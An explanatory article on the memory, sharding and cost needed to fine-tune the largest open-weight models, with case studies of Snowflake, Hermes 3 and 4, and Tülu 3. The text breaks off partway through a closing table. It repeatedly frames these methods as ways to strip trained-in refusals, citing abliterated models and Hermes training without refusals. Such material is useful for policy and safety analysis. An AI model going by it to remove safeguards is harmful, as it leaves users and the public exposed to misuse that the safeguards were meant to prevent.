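# Hardware as a barrier to modifying the largest open-weight AI models

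## What it takes to hold and change a very large model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that the developer's training procedure adjusted step by step until the model produced useful text. Large language models handle text as tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. To process a token, a computer multiplies a list of numbers representing it by one matrix of weights after another. The biggest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights, and a few have more than a trillion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion. Downloading such a model takes time and disk space, but changing what it does requires a computer that can hold the weights in memory and, with some methods, several times as much additional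 data. This requirement is a barrier for anyone who wants to alter the model, including to remove its safeguards.

A company that keeps its weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude, runs the model on machines it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts and place filters around the model. It loses these controls when people download the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people run open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer has little view of what they do. The safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to refuse certain requests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual order of training. A very long first stage trains the model on general text, and a short later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning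 brings its answers into line with human preferences. Refusals learned in that later stage are stored in the parameter values, like everything else the model can do, and anyone with the file can change them by training the model on different examples. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) notes that fine-tuning can add desirable behaviours or remove undesirable ones, and the procedure is the same whether the developer or someone else decides which behaviours are undesirable.

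People commonly modify open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests. CBS News searched Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, for "abliterated", the trade term for such models, and found more than 8,000. But the count doesn't separate models by size, and a model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single graphics card, so the count is weak evidence about models fifty or a hundred times larger.

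There are three ways to change a model. Full-parameter fine-tuning continues the training and updates every parameter. Adapter training leaves the downloaded weights as they are, adds small new matrices beside them and trains only those. In weight editing, someone calculates new values for some of the parameters and writes them into the file without a training run. Editing needs the least memory because it doesn't use the data structures required for training, and a program can in principle edit one piece of the file at a time. However, someone still has to run the whole model to see what the edit did. The 2026 edit of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model, made this method a matter of public dispute. Most of what follows concerns the two training methods, because model size is a bigger obstacle for them than for editing.

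### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the computer runs example text through the model and measures how far the predictions were from the right answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. A program called an optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters slightly.

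The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer states. Mixed-precision training does most of the multiplication in 16-bit numbers, which are faster and take less memory, but keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates, because a very small change to a 16-bit number can be lost to rounding.

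Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what this costs for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its 16-bit gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the running average of gradients
- 4 bytes for the running average of their squares

Training takes a total of 16 bytes of memory per parameter, of which the model's weights account for 2. GPT-2, the example used in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, which occupy 3 GB but need at least 24 GB in training. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 terabytes and DeepSeek-V3 needs 10.7 terabytes. The software company Snowflake later started from the Llama figure when it worked to fit that model on one server.

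A GPU, the processor that does this work, has its own fast memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built Llama 3.1 405B, describes servers, or nodes, that each have eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory apiece, for a total of 640 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, full-parameter training would fill eleven such nodes for the Llama model and seventeen for DeepSeek-V3, not counting several items discussed below.

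The figure of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the training recipe, and other recipes give other totals. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, assume 32-bit gradients but 16-bit running averages, and arrive at 14 bytes. Dettmers and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, report 1.2 terabytes for the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3, or about 7 bytes per parameter. Some optimizers also keep coarser statistics, at some risk to the quality of the training. Even at 7 bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model takes 2.8 terabytes, which is too much for a single server and requires five nodes.

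### The weights alone

Someone who keeps the original weights frozen doesn't need to store their gradients, 32-bit copies or running averages. That leaves the model itself, whose size is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule of thumb to decide what will fit on the available hardware, and lists 16, 8 and 4 bits as the usual choices. BF16 is a 16-bit format and FP8 is an 8-bit format. Reducing the number of bits is called quantization, and it reduces accuracy somewhat.

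| What the hardware must hold | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3, 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter training with Adam | 16 | 6,480 GB (11 nodes) | 10,736 GB (17 nodes) |
| Frozen weights in BF16 | 2 | 810 GB (2 nodes) | 1,342 GB (3 nodes) |
| Frozen weights in FP8 | 1 | 405 GB (1 node) | 671 GB (2 nodes) |
| Frozen weights in 4-bit | 0.5 | 203 GB (3 GPUs) | 336 GB (5 GPUs) |

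The node counts come from simple division by 640 GB, and the GPU counts from division by 80 GB, with no allowance for anything but weights. (Zhang and Su give 1,250 GB for DeepSeek-V3 in BF16. They count in binary gigabytes, and the quantity is the same 1,342 GB.)

As the table shows, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on one node in its original BF16 form. Meta had to run it across two machines until it switched to FP8, which also raised throughput by up to 50 per cent in the stage where the model reads the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 is 31 GB too large for a single node, so a server with slightly more memory could hold it. Such increases in server memory make up a good part of the later history of this subject.

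### Training beside the model instead of in it

In 2021, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model while keeping its original weights frozen. The method relies on a guess that fine-tuning makes a simple change to each weight matrix, even where the matrix itself is not simple. If so, one can write the change as the product of two thin matrices and train only those.

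In symbols, a layer of the original model takes an input *x* and computes *W*₀*x*, where *W*₀ is a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns. With an adapter the layer computes

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small. *W*₀ never moves. *B* starts at zero, so on the first step the altered model behaves exactly like the original, and training then moves it away. The number of trained values falls from *d* × *k* to *r* × (*d* + *k*).

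Llama 3.1 405B represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so a square matrix in it has 16,384 × 16,384 values, or about 268 million. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × (16,384 + 16,384) = 524,288 values, or 0.2 per cent as many. At 16 bytes per value, training the adapter takes about 8 MB of memory, while training the full matrix would take 4.3 GB. If the same proportion held across the whole model, the adapters would have about 800 million values and take about 13 GB with their gradients and optimizer states, compared with 810 GB for the frozen weights.

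Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, which is the size of the model's 175 billion weights at two bytes each. LoRA removes nearly all the memory that training adds, but the model itself must still be loaded because every example passes forward through it and every gradient passes back. In their tests, LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning or did slightly better, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

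The trained adapter is also small. With a rank of four and adapters on only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the GPT-3 adapter was a 35 MB file. Anyone who has the original model can add such a file to it, so the adapter's maker needs the memory and effort for training, but others need only enough hardware to run the result. The maker or a user can also compute *W*₀ + *BA* once and save an ordinary model with the change built in. Isambard-AI's *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of a British supercomputer, notes that this merge requires the full-precision weights, so anyone who trained on a compressed copy needs the full-size model again for this step.

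QLoRA, a 2023 paper by Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington, reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model by compressing its frozen weights. The requirement fell from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which one professional graphics card could supply, and the training took 24 hours. The method stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. When the calculation reaches a matrix, the program expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded version. The adapters stay in 16 bits throughout, and because they train on top of the 4-bit weights, they can make up for some of the error that compression introduces.

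Four-bit storage takes slightly more than half a byte per parameter. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so to use them well the software divides the weights into blocks of 64 and stores a scaling constant for each block. At 32 bits each, these constants would add half a bit per parameter, but Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the constants too. That still adds about 6 GB to the 405-billion-parameter model. Other "4-bit" formats are larger still because they keep selected parts of the model at higher precision. The figures in the bottom row of the table are therefore best read as minimums.

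Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched the performance of 16-bit fine-tuning, but they had the resources to compare it directly with full training only on models far smaller than those discussed here. Their paper could not establish whether 4-bit training works as well on a model with several hundred billion parameters.

The Isambard-AI tutorial compares the memory that three methods need to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a student to work with. Full fine-tuning takes about 119 GiB, LoRA about 16 GiB and QLoRA about 5 GiB. For a model fifty times the size, the steps are the same and the ratios are roughly the same. At that size, only QLoRA, at about 250 GiB, would fit on a single node with room to spare.

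### What the tidy figures leave out

The memory figures so far count only values stored for each parameter. Training also produces activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. The memory they take up grows with the amount of text in each training step. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that GPT-2, whose weights take up 3 GB, needed about 60 GB for activations when trained on 32 sequences of a thousand tokens at a time.

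The standard remedy is gradient checkpointing, which keeps only some of the activations, typically one set per layer, and recalculates the rest when the backward pass reaches them. For GPT-2, this reduced memory use from 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and storing 16,384 numbers per layer at two bytes each takes 4.1 MB per token, so a single sequence of 4,096 tokens needs roughly 17 GB for checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer and narrower layers and needs under 4 GB for a sequence of the same length. Shortening the sequences or processing them one at a time reduces memory use further but makes the run slower.

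In adapter training, activations take more memory than the adapters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues measured 26 MB of adapter weights and 567 MB of gradients for the adapters' inputs. Checkpointing cut the gradients to 18 MB per sequence. The frozen 4-bit model took about 5 GB. Shrinking the adapters further therefore saves very little memory.

Some memory is also wasted, because it fills up with pieces of different sizes and lifetimes that leave gaps too small to use. Zhang and Su estimate the loss at 5 to 30 per cent, and add another 0.8 to 2 GB per GPU for buffers that hold data in transit. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs fail from lack of usable memory when over 30 per cent of it was still free.

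Measured memory use is therefore higher than the size of the weights suggests. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of language models for finance, reports that adapter training took nearly 31 GB for a 16-bit Llama 3 8B with 16 GB of weights, and 8.3 GB for the 4-bit version with 4 GB of weights, about double in both cases. For the 4-bit Llama 3 70B, however, the total was 43 GB against 38 GB of weights. The extra memory grows more slowly than the model, so doubling the size of the weights would overestimate what very large models need, but a planner who left no margin would run out of memory.

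### Splitting a model across GPUs

A node's 640 GB of memory is split across eight GPUs with 80 GB each, and by default training software makes poor use of it. The simplest way to train on several GPUs is to give each one a complete copy of the model and a different share of the examples. Mouzakitis (2025) ran into the limits of this method in *Distributed fine-tuning at scale*, a test that the cloud company Nscale published on its own blog. He tried adapter training on a 70-billion-parameter model derived from Llama (it carries the DeepSeek-R1 name but is about a tenth the size of the real R1), using a node with eight GPUs of 64 GB. The model file was 132 GB and the node had 512 GB in total, but training failed because no single GPU could hold a whole copy. It worked when he stored the model in 4 bits, or when he left it uncompressed and divided it over the GPUs of two nodes.

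This division is called sharding. ZeRO, a method that Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, does it in three stages. The first splits the optimizer states across the GPUs, the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the weights. With all three, the memory needed per GPU falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. In 2019, when the largest published language model had 11 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB of memory, which 1,024 GPUs could share at 16 GB each. Zhang and Su calculate that for DeepSeek-V3, in a layout that also uses 1,024 GPUs, full sharding cuts the memory per GPU from about 82 GB to under 10 GB.

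With full sharding, each GPU stores only part of the weights, so the GPUs must send each other the missing pieces just before they are needed and discard them after use. According to *ZeRO++* (2023), a later refinement, every training step sends all the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and the gradients once. Training only adapters makes the gradients tiny, but the weights must still be sent twice. For Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, each GPU would receive 1.6 terabytes per step. That would take about 32 seconds over the 400-gigabit-per-second links between GPUs in different servers in Meta's clusters, while the arithmetic on one sequence of 4,096 tokens would take an H100 about 17 seconds. The GPU would therefore be idle for half the time or more unless each step processed more text or the weights were compressed before being sent.

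One can also split the model so that the weights stay in place and the intermediate results move. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or server a run of consecutive layers. Each stage sends 16,384 numbers per token to the next, about 134 MB for the same sequence, which an ordinary network can carry, but it is difficult to keep all the stages busy at once. Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into strips so that all the GPUs work on the same layer together, which requires them to exchange results inside every layer. This is practical within a server but can be very slow across servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, their GPUs ran at less than 5 per cent of their rated speed.

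This is why the links between chips matter as much as the chips. Nvidia's data-centre servers connect their GPUs by NVLink, a dedicated high-speed link, and Meta's engineers arranged the training of Llama 3.1 405B so that the kind of splitting that needs the most communication stayed inside one server. *TD-Pipe* (2025), a paper on running models over several GPUs, notes that such links greatly improve communication but make the server considerably more expensive. A set of cheap graphics cards may have the same total memory and still be much worse for this purpose.

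Splitting a very large model across GPUs takes work even for a well-equipped team. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia engineers trained a 253-billion-parameter model. Its weights take about 500 GB in BF16, and a single tensor occupied 26 GB. Each node had eight H100s and 2 terabytes of host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the main processor. Because the layers were of unequal size, the engineers had to insert dummy layers to balance the pipeline. They also used profiling tools to trace where memory ran out, both on the GPUs during training and in host memory while saving the model. They settled on splitting layers into strips across eight GPUs, with eighteen pipeline stages, a two-way split of long texts and two parallel copies of the model, for a total of 576 GPUs. Training only adapters doesn't require that many. But the problems with uneven layers and crashes on saving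 come from splitting the model, so a smaller group that splits one should expect some of them and will have fewer people to fix them.

### Borrowing memory from the rest of the computer

Host memory is slower than GPU memory but cheaper, and there is usually more of it. Nvidia's nodes in the example above had three times as much host memory as GPU memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 with 650 GB left over. Offloading means keeping part of the model or its optimizer states in host memory or on disk. The system then either moves each part to the GPU when it is needed or does that part of the calculation on the main processor.

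Dettmers and colleagues used a mild form of offloading in QLoRA, where optimizer states move to host memory when a long text causes a spike in memory use and move back for the update. Heavier offloading slows training. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfers between GPU and host took up to half of the training time, and they designed ZeRO partly to avoid this. *TD-Pipe* adds that several GPUs offloading at once compete for the same connection to the main processor, so the method scales badly within a server. That objection applies to systems built for high throughput, meaning many users and fast answers. The delay matters much less to someone who wants to alter a model once and can let a machine run for a week.

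Offloading suits one family of models particularly well.

### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, the main block of weights is divided into 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. For each token, a small component called the router scores each of the 256 experts, uses only the eight with the highest scores, and combines their outputs, weighted by score. In total, each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. These 37 billion are called the active parameters.

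Using only a few experts per token reduces arithmetic but not storage. The next token may go to eight different experts, and in a training step of 4,096 tokens each expert in a layer receives 128 of them on average, so all the experts have to be available. By Zhang and Su's layer-by-layer count, the experts make up about 656 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, or 98 per cent of the model. The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs therefore depends on its total parameters, while the computation depends on the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters to store than Llama 3.1 405B but needs about an eleventh of the multiplication.

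That lopsidedness makes it practical to split a model between the GPU and the host computer. An expert that handles a few tokens at a time needs little computing power, so it can stay in host memory and run on the main processor while the GPU does the rest. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* describes using the free program llama.cpp this way to run models that exceed the GPU's memory, with the experts in host memory and the attention layers, which every token uses, on the GPU. The same division later made it possible to train adapters for DeepSeek-V3 on consumer GPUs.

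### How little arithmetic there is

If the model fits in memory, adapter training should be faster than full-parameter training because it needs about four operations per active parameter per token instead of six. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses two more to carry the error signal back through the layers. Full-parameter training uses another two to compute the gradient of each weight, a step that adapter training skips for the frozen weights. Hu and colleagues measured a gain of roughly this kind on GPT-3, where adapter training processed 43 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 32.5 for full training.

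A fine-tuning set of 5 million tokens, or 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, is realistic. Dettmers and colleagues got better chatbots from 9,000 good examples than from a set of 450,000, and the Isambard-AI tutorial visibly changes a model's behaviour with 3,200. For speed, Meta reports that its H100s each sustained around 400 trillion operations per second while training Llama 3.1 405B, about 40 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum.

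For DeepSeek-V3, the total is 4 × 37 billion × 5 million, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take one H100 about half an hour. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 8.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take a little over five and a half hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes for a related Nvidia chip, the arithmetic would cost about $1 for DeepSeek-V3 and $11 for Llama 3.1 405B.

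Neither job could run on one H100 in this form, because neither model fits in 80 GB of memory, and real runs are less efficient. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which increases the computation by half. A poorly connected group of GPUs might reach 5 per cent of its rated speed, where Meta reached 40, and so take eight times as long. With both slowdowns, the Llama job needs 68 GPU-hours, which is still a working day on one eight-GPU node and costs about 135 dollars.

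The imbalance between memory and computing needs is even clearer in full-parameter training. At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven nodes to hold it. At Meta's speeds, those 88 GPUs would finish the computation for 5 million tokens in under six minutes, so it takes that many because of the memory they provide. The main obstacle to changing a very large model is therefore bringing enough memory together in one place and splitting the model across it without crashes or crippling data traffic. Raw computing power, which made the model expensive to create, matters much less. DeepSeek spent 2.66 million GPU-hours on the first stage of training V3 and 5,000 on the later stage that shaped how it answers.

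### Three actors

The size of that obstacle depends on who faces it, so it helps to use three actors as reference points. The divisions between them are for convenience, and no published standard defines them.

The first is an individual with a workstation that has one or a few graphics cards, with 24 or 48 GB of memory each, and perhaps several hundred gigabytes of host memory. This person has plenty of time but little money to spend beyond the machine, and must rely on free software written by others for all the engineering.

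A small group with about 10,000 dollars can buy 5,000 GPU-hours at 2 dollars each. DeepSeek reports using the same amount for the official post-training of V3, excluding all the experiments that came before. That would pay for one eight-GPU node for 26 days, or eleven nodes for 57 hours. The group can therefore rent enough memory even for full-parameter training, but only briefly, and a layout that takes a week to debug could use up the money before training starts.

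The last actor is a company or a state. It owns clusters or can rent them for as long as it needs, and it employs specialists in splitting models across GPUs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, and Meta used up to 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. Full training of DeepSeek-V3 would fill seventeen nodes, which is no barrier to an actor of that size.

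## Llama 3.1 405B on one server and on small clusters

Llama 3.1 405B is hard to fit on small hardware because it is dense, so it has no rarely used experts that could be kept in host memory while the GPUs handle the rest. Meta published the weights in July 2024, and within about six months three organisations had documented ways to modify them with far less equipment than Meta's. Snowflake trained adapters on a single node. Nous Research, an AI start-up, trained all the parameters on 16 nodes, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, did so on 32.

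### Adapter training on one node

Snowflake set out to fit the job on one node with eight 80 GB H100s. Its team was unusually well qualified, since Samyam Rajbhandari, who led the work, and Jeff Rasley, who took part, had both helped develop ZeRO at Microsoft. The team counted 408 billion parameters, with 330 billion in the feed-forward blocks, 76 billion in the attention layers and 2 billion elsewhere.

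Without sharding, full-parameter training would need 6.5 terabytes of memory per GPU. ZeRO's three stages of sharding, applied across the eight GPUs of a single node, lower this to 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8 terabytes per GPU. Even the third stage requires ten times the memory each GPU has, though ZeRO would save more with more GPUs. The team started from the second stage and reduced the memory requirement in steps.

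| Step | Memory needed per GPU | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter training with ZeRO stage 2 | 1.4 TB | |
| Train only adapters (LoRA, rank 64) | 825 GB | about 575 GB |
| Store the frozen weights in FP8 | 417 GB | 408 GB |
| Shard the frozen weights across eight GPUs | 60 GB | 357 GB |

The adapters are attached to every matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks. By Snowflake's formula, they contain about 2.5 billion trained values, or 0.6 per cent of the model. With everything else frozen, nearly all of the remaining 825 GB is the model, because each GPU still keeps a complete copy in BF16.

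Storing the frozen weights in FP8 halves the size of that copy. This is easier than storing weights in training that way, because the program doesn't compute gradients for frozen weights. Sharding the copy then leaves each GPU with an eighth of every frozen matrix. Each GPU fetches the rest from the others over NVLink, which keeps the delay small.

At 60 GB the job appears to fit, but that figure leaves out most of the working memory. The team estimated four further items for each GPU, assuming that it processes 1,000 tokens at a time:

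- about 4 GB for activation checkpoints
- about 3 GB for the full activations of one layer, which the GPU recalculates between checkpoints
- about 5.5 GB for the last step of the model, which turns its internal numbers into scores for 128,000 possible tokens
- about 4.1 GB for the adapters and their optimizer states

Snowflake puts the total at roughly 14 GB, which would bring each GPU to 74 GB, although the listed items add up to nearly 17 GB. Either way, only 3 to 6 GB is left for communication buffers and the gaps that build up in GPU memory, and Zhang and Su estimate at least 5 per cent for the gaps alone. The team therefore made the run fit by moving some of the frozen matrices to host memory while the GPUs were not using them.

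Every step is necessary on this hardware. Without LoRA, each GPU would need about 800 GB. Without FP8, each GPU's one-eighth share of the frozen weights would take up 102 GB, and without sharding, the weights would take up more than 400 GB on every GPU. Offloading is the only step that a little more memory would make unnecessary, and the team dropped it when it used two nodes.

The engineers wrote the whole system as a replacement for one standard component of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. They contributed the code to DeepSpeed, the library that includes ZeRO, so others can install it without having to develop it themselves. In a companion post, Snowflake describes software for running the model on a single node with H100s or the older A100s, so anyone who modifies the model on one server can also run it there.

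### What the single node costs in time

Training on 20 million tokens took about 24 hours on one node and about 4 hours on two, so the total fell from 192 GPU-hours to 64. The main difference Snowflake names between the two set-ups is offloading, which suggests that most of the extra time on one node was spent moving weights between host memory and the GPUs.

Counting operations gives a similar result. At four operations per parameter per token, 20 million tokens require about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each GPU in the single node therefore did about 47 trillion useful operations per second, roughly an eighth of the rate Meta's H100s sustained when training the model. With two nodes, each GPU ran at about a third of Meta's rate.

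A day is still a short time for this purpose. Twenty million tokens is about 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each, far more than the 9,000 good examples Dettmers and colleagues used to build their better chatbots. The length of each text is a tighter limit. The memory budget is based on 1,000 tokens, and Snowflake gives no other sequence length for the timed runs. At 4,096 tokens, the activation checkpoints alone would take about 17 GB per GPU instead of 4 GB, so a single node would have to offload much more of the model and run more slowly. This would matter little for training on short questions and answers, but would seriously hinder training a model to reason over many pages.

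Nutanix, which sells software for running data centres, trained an adapter for a 405-billion-parameter model across several nodes without offloading any parameters. The run took 8 hours and 24 minutes and produced a 1.62 GB adapter, about one five-hundredth the size of the model in BF16. The engineers then merged the adapter into the full-precision weights on the CPU of a machine with 3.9 TB of RAM.

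### Whether the result is as good

A run can finish and still produce a worse model. Snowflake checked its method by comparing the training loss, the model's average error on the examples it is learning from, with and without each optimisation. The examples came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. This comparison would expose a programming error or a severe loss of precision, but it can't show that the finished model answers new questions as well as one trained in 16 bits, or one trained in full. Snowflake's post gives no benchmark scores that would. Nutanix reports a loss of about 1.13 on examples held back from training and 1.11 on the training examples. The small gap suggests that the model did not merely memorise its examples, since it would then have done much worse on the held-back ones. These figures don't show how low the loss would have gone with full training.

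FP8 is a milder form of compression than four-bit. Meta runs the model in FP8, and Nous used FP8 copies for its 405B benchmark tests in 2024. Four-bit weights would be more useful when memory is short, because they take at least 203 GB, or about 25 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU node, compared with 51 GB per GPU for FP8. That would make offloading unnecessary and leave space for longer texts.

Most of the evidence on the quality of 4-bit training comes from smaller models. Dettmers and colleagues found that it matched 16-bit fine-tuning, but their largest model had 65 billion parameters. In *Multi-GPU Fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 70B with FSDP and QLoRA*, Marie (2024) used the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with two rented 24 GB consumer graphics cards and a lot of host memory. At the same ratio of GPU memory to parameters, Llama 3.1 405B would need about twelve such cards, more than an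 ordinary workstation can hold. Marie also warns that fine-tuning a large model on a single consumer card by offloading to host memory would be extremely slow, even with a high-end CPU.

By simple arithmetic, 4-bit adapter training should fit comfortably on one node. Runs at 65 or 70 billion parameters can't establish how much quality would be lost at 405 billion, though there is some reason for optimism because the adapters can correct part of the rounding error. The convincing test would be to train the same 405B model on the same examples in 4 and in 16 bits, then score both versions on held-out tasks.

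### Full training at Nous Research

*Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes updating all the weights of models this large as often impractical and presents adapters and QLoRA among the alternatives. Nous had updated all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B within weeks of its release to make Hermes 3 405B. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) describe Hermes 3 405B as a "neutrally-aligned" assistant that follows its instructions closely and does not refuse on moral grounds. They argue that guardrails belong in the systems built around a model, and they removed refusals from the training data.

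Nous trained its 8B and 70B models on six nodes of eight H100s each, but the 405B model ran out of memory on a similar set-up. The engineers were using PyTorch's standard tool for full sharding, which works like ZeRO's third stage. After several trials, they concluded that the model needed at least seven nodes, with parameters offloaded to host memory. Seven nodes have 4.5 terabytes of GPU memory, while full training needs about 6.5 terabytes. Host memory presumably made up the difference, though the report does not break down the total. Offloading reduced training efficiency by an estimated 45 per cent.

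For the final run, Nous used 16 nodes with 128 GPUs and 10.2 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It trained the model for four passes over about 390 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Nous reports using 2,086 GPU-hours, which is a little over 16 hours of running time on 128 GPUs. Collecting and filtering the data had taken from March to August 2024.

The figure of 2,086 GPU-hours looks low. It implies that each GPU averaged about 500 trillion useful operations per second, while Meta's larger and more specialised team sustained 400 trillion, so the count may leave something out. It also covers only one run. Teknium and colleagues needed further work to find that the 405B model did better at half the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) they had used for the smaller models, and they also ran trials that ended in memory errors. Even so, a small group with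 10,000 dollars could pay for this run twice. On the minimum of seven nodes, at 45 per cent lower efficiency, the same training would take roughly 3,800 GPU-hours and just under three days, which would fit the budget if it worked the first time.

With simple sharding, each GPU works on its own sequence, so 128 GPUs process at least 128 sequences before each update. Adding nodes solves the memory problem but raises this minimum batch size, and larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. Teknium and colleagues expected future 405B runs to need tensor parallelism or something similar, so that several GPUs could share a sequence.

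Nous also used adapters in a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO compares the model in training with an unchanged reference copy, and holding two complete 405B models would have doubled the memory for weights. An adapter avoids this because the frozen model can serve as the reference. DPO gave the larger models a negligible improvement, so Nous released them without it.

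Hermes 3 405B was about as capable as Meta's own assistant version of the model. Teknium and colleagues report 17 benchmarks, of which Hermes scored higher on nine and Meta's version on eight. Hermes did better on graduate-level science questions (44.8 against 42.7), but clearly worse on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (54.1 against 63.5), and on hard mathematics problems (30.9 against 36.0). A start-up had replaced Meta's later training with its own and lost only a little general ability.

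### Reinforcement learning on 32 nodes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied a longer recipe to the same model. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes its three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2 started from the base version, which comes before the training in which Meta taught the assistant to refuse. Anyone who starts there has no safety training to undo and only needs to train a useful assistant, though Ai2 also included safety in its goals.

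The third stage demands much more of the hardware than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model has to write answers as well as learn from them. Ai2 used 256 GPUs in 32 nodes. One copy of the model, split over 16 GPUs, wrote answers to mathematics problems, and the other 240 GPUs trained a second copy on the results. Each round took about 550 seconds for writing and 1,500 for training, plus 25 seconds to send the updated weights to the first copy. To save computation, the team used a model with only 8 billion parameters to estimate how well an answer was likely to turn out.

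*TÜLU 3* (2024), the full technical report, which Ai2 later extended with the 405B results, reports that the reinforcement learning run took 46 hours. That is about 11,800 GPU-hours, or about 80 rounds at the speeds above, not counting the two earlier stages. GPUs failed to synchronise and timed out while waiting for one another, and some hardware broke down, so engineers had to watch the job and restart it. Sending the weights between the two copies worked only after the developers of vLLM, the program that ran the writing copy, suggested a fix. Ai2 had little room to try different settings because each attempt needed so much computing time. It had also planned to train for longer, but reached the limit of its computing resources while the model's mathematics scores were still rising, and released the last version it had saved.

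Ai2 reports that Tülu 3 405B beat Meta's assistant version and Hermes 3 405B on many standard benchmarks, and did somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3, especially when safety tests were included. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics performance more at 405 billion parameters than at 8 or 70 billion. The team had already made the same recipe work on its smaller models, but still ran into new failures at this size.

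### Hermes 4 and the cost of a larger change

In 2025 Nous trained Llama 3.1 405B again, with far more data. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, most of it synthetic. About 3.5 million of the examples contain long chains of reasoning. Nous trained the 405B model on 56 billion tokens, about three passes over the dataset, using 192 Nvidia B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. The run took 71,616 GPU-hours, or between 15 and 16 days on all 192. This time the engineers combined full sharding with tensor parallelism, as they had recommended after Hermes 3, and the report describes no crashes or memory failures at 405B.

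This training changed the model more deeply. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, Hermes 4 405B scored 81.9 per cent when it reasoned at length before answering and 11.4 per cent when it did not. Nous also measured refusals using 166 prompts in 32 categories that commercial models tend to decline. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, though in three categories, including self-harm and harm to minors, Nous counts a refusal as the better answer. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, while Hermes 4 scored 43.2 without reasoning and 57.1 with it. The difference is large, though the exact scores may be imprecise because Nous wrote the test itself and another AI model judged the answers.

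Checking the result also takes hardware. Teknium and colleagues note that evaluating the larger models could occupy an entire B200 node for several days. An individual or small group that alters such a model and wants to know what else has changed needs similar computing time, even though the training run may have lasted only a day.

### What full training has achieved and adapters have not

The documented runs differ enormously in scale.

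| Run | Hardware | Amount of training | Reported time | GPU-hours |
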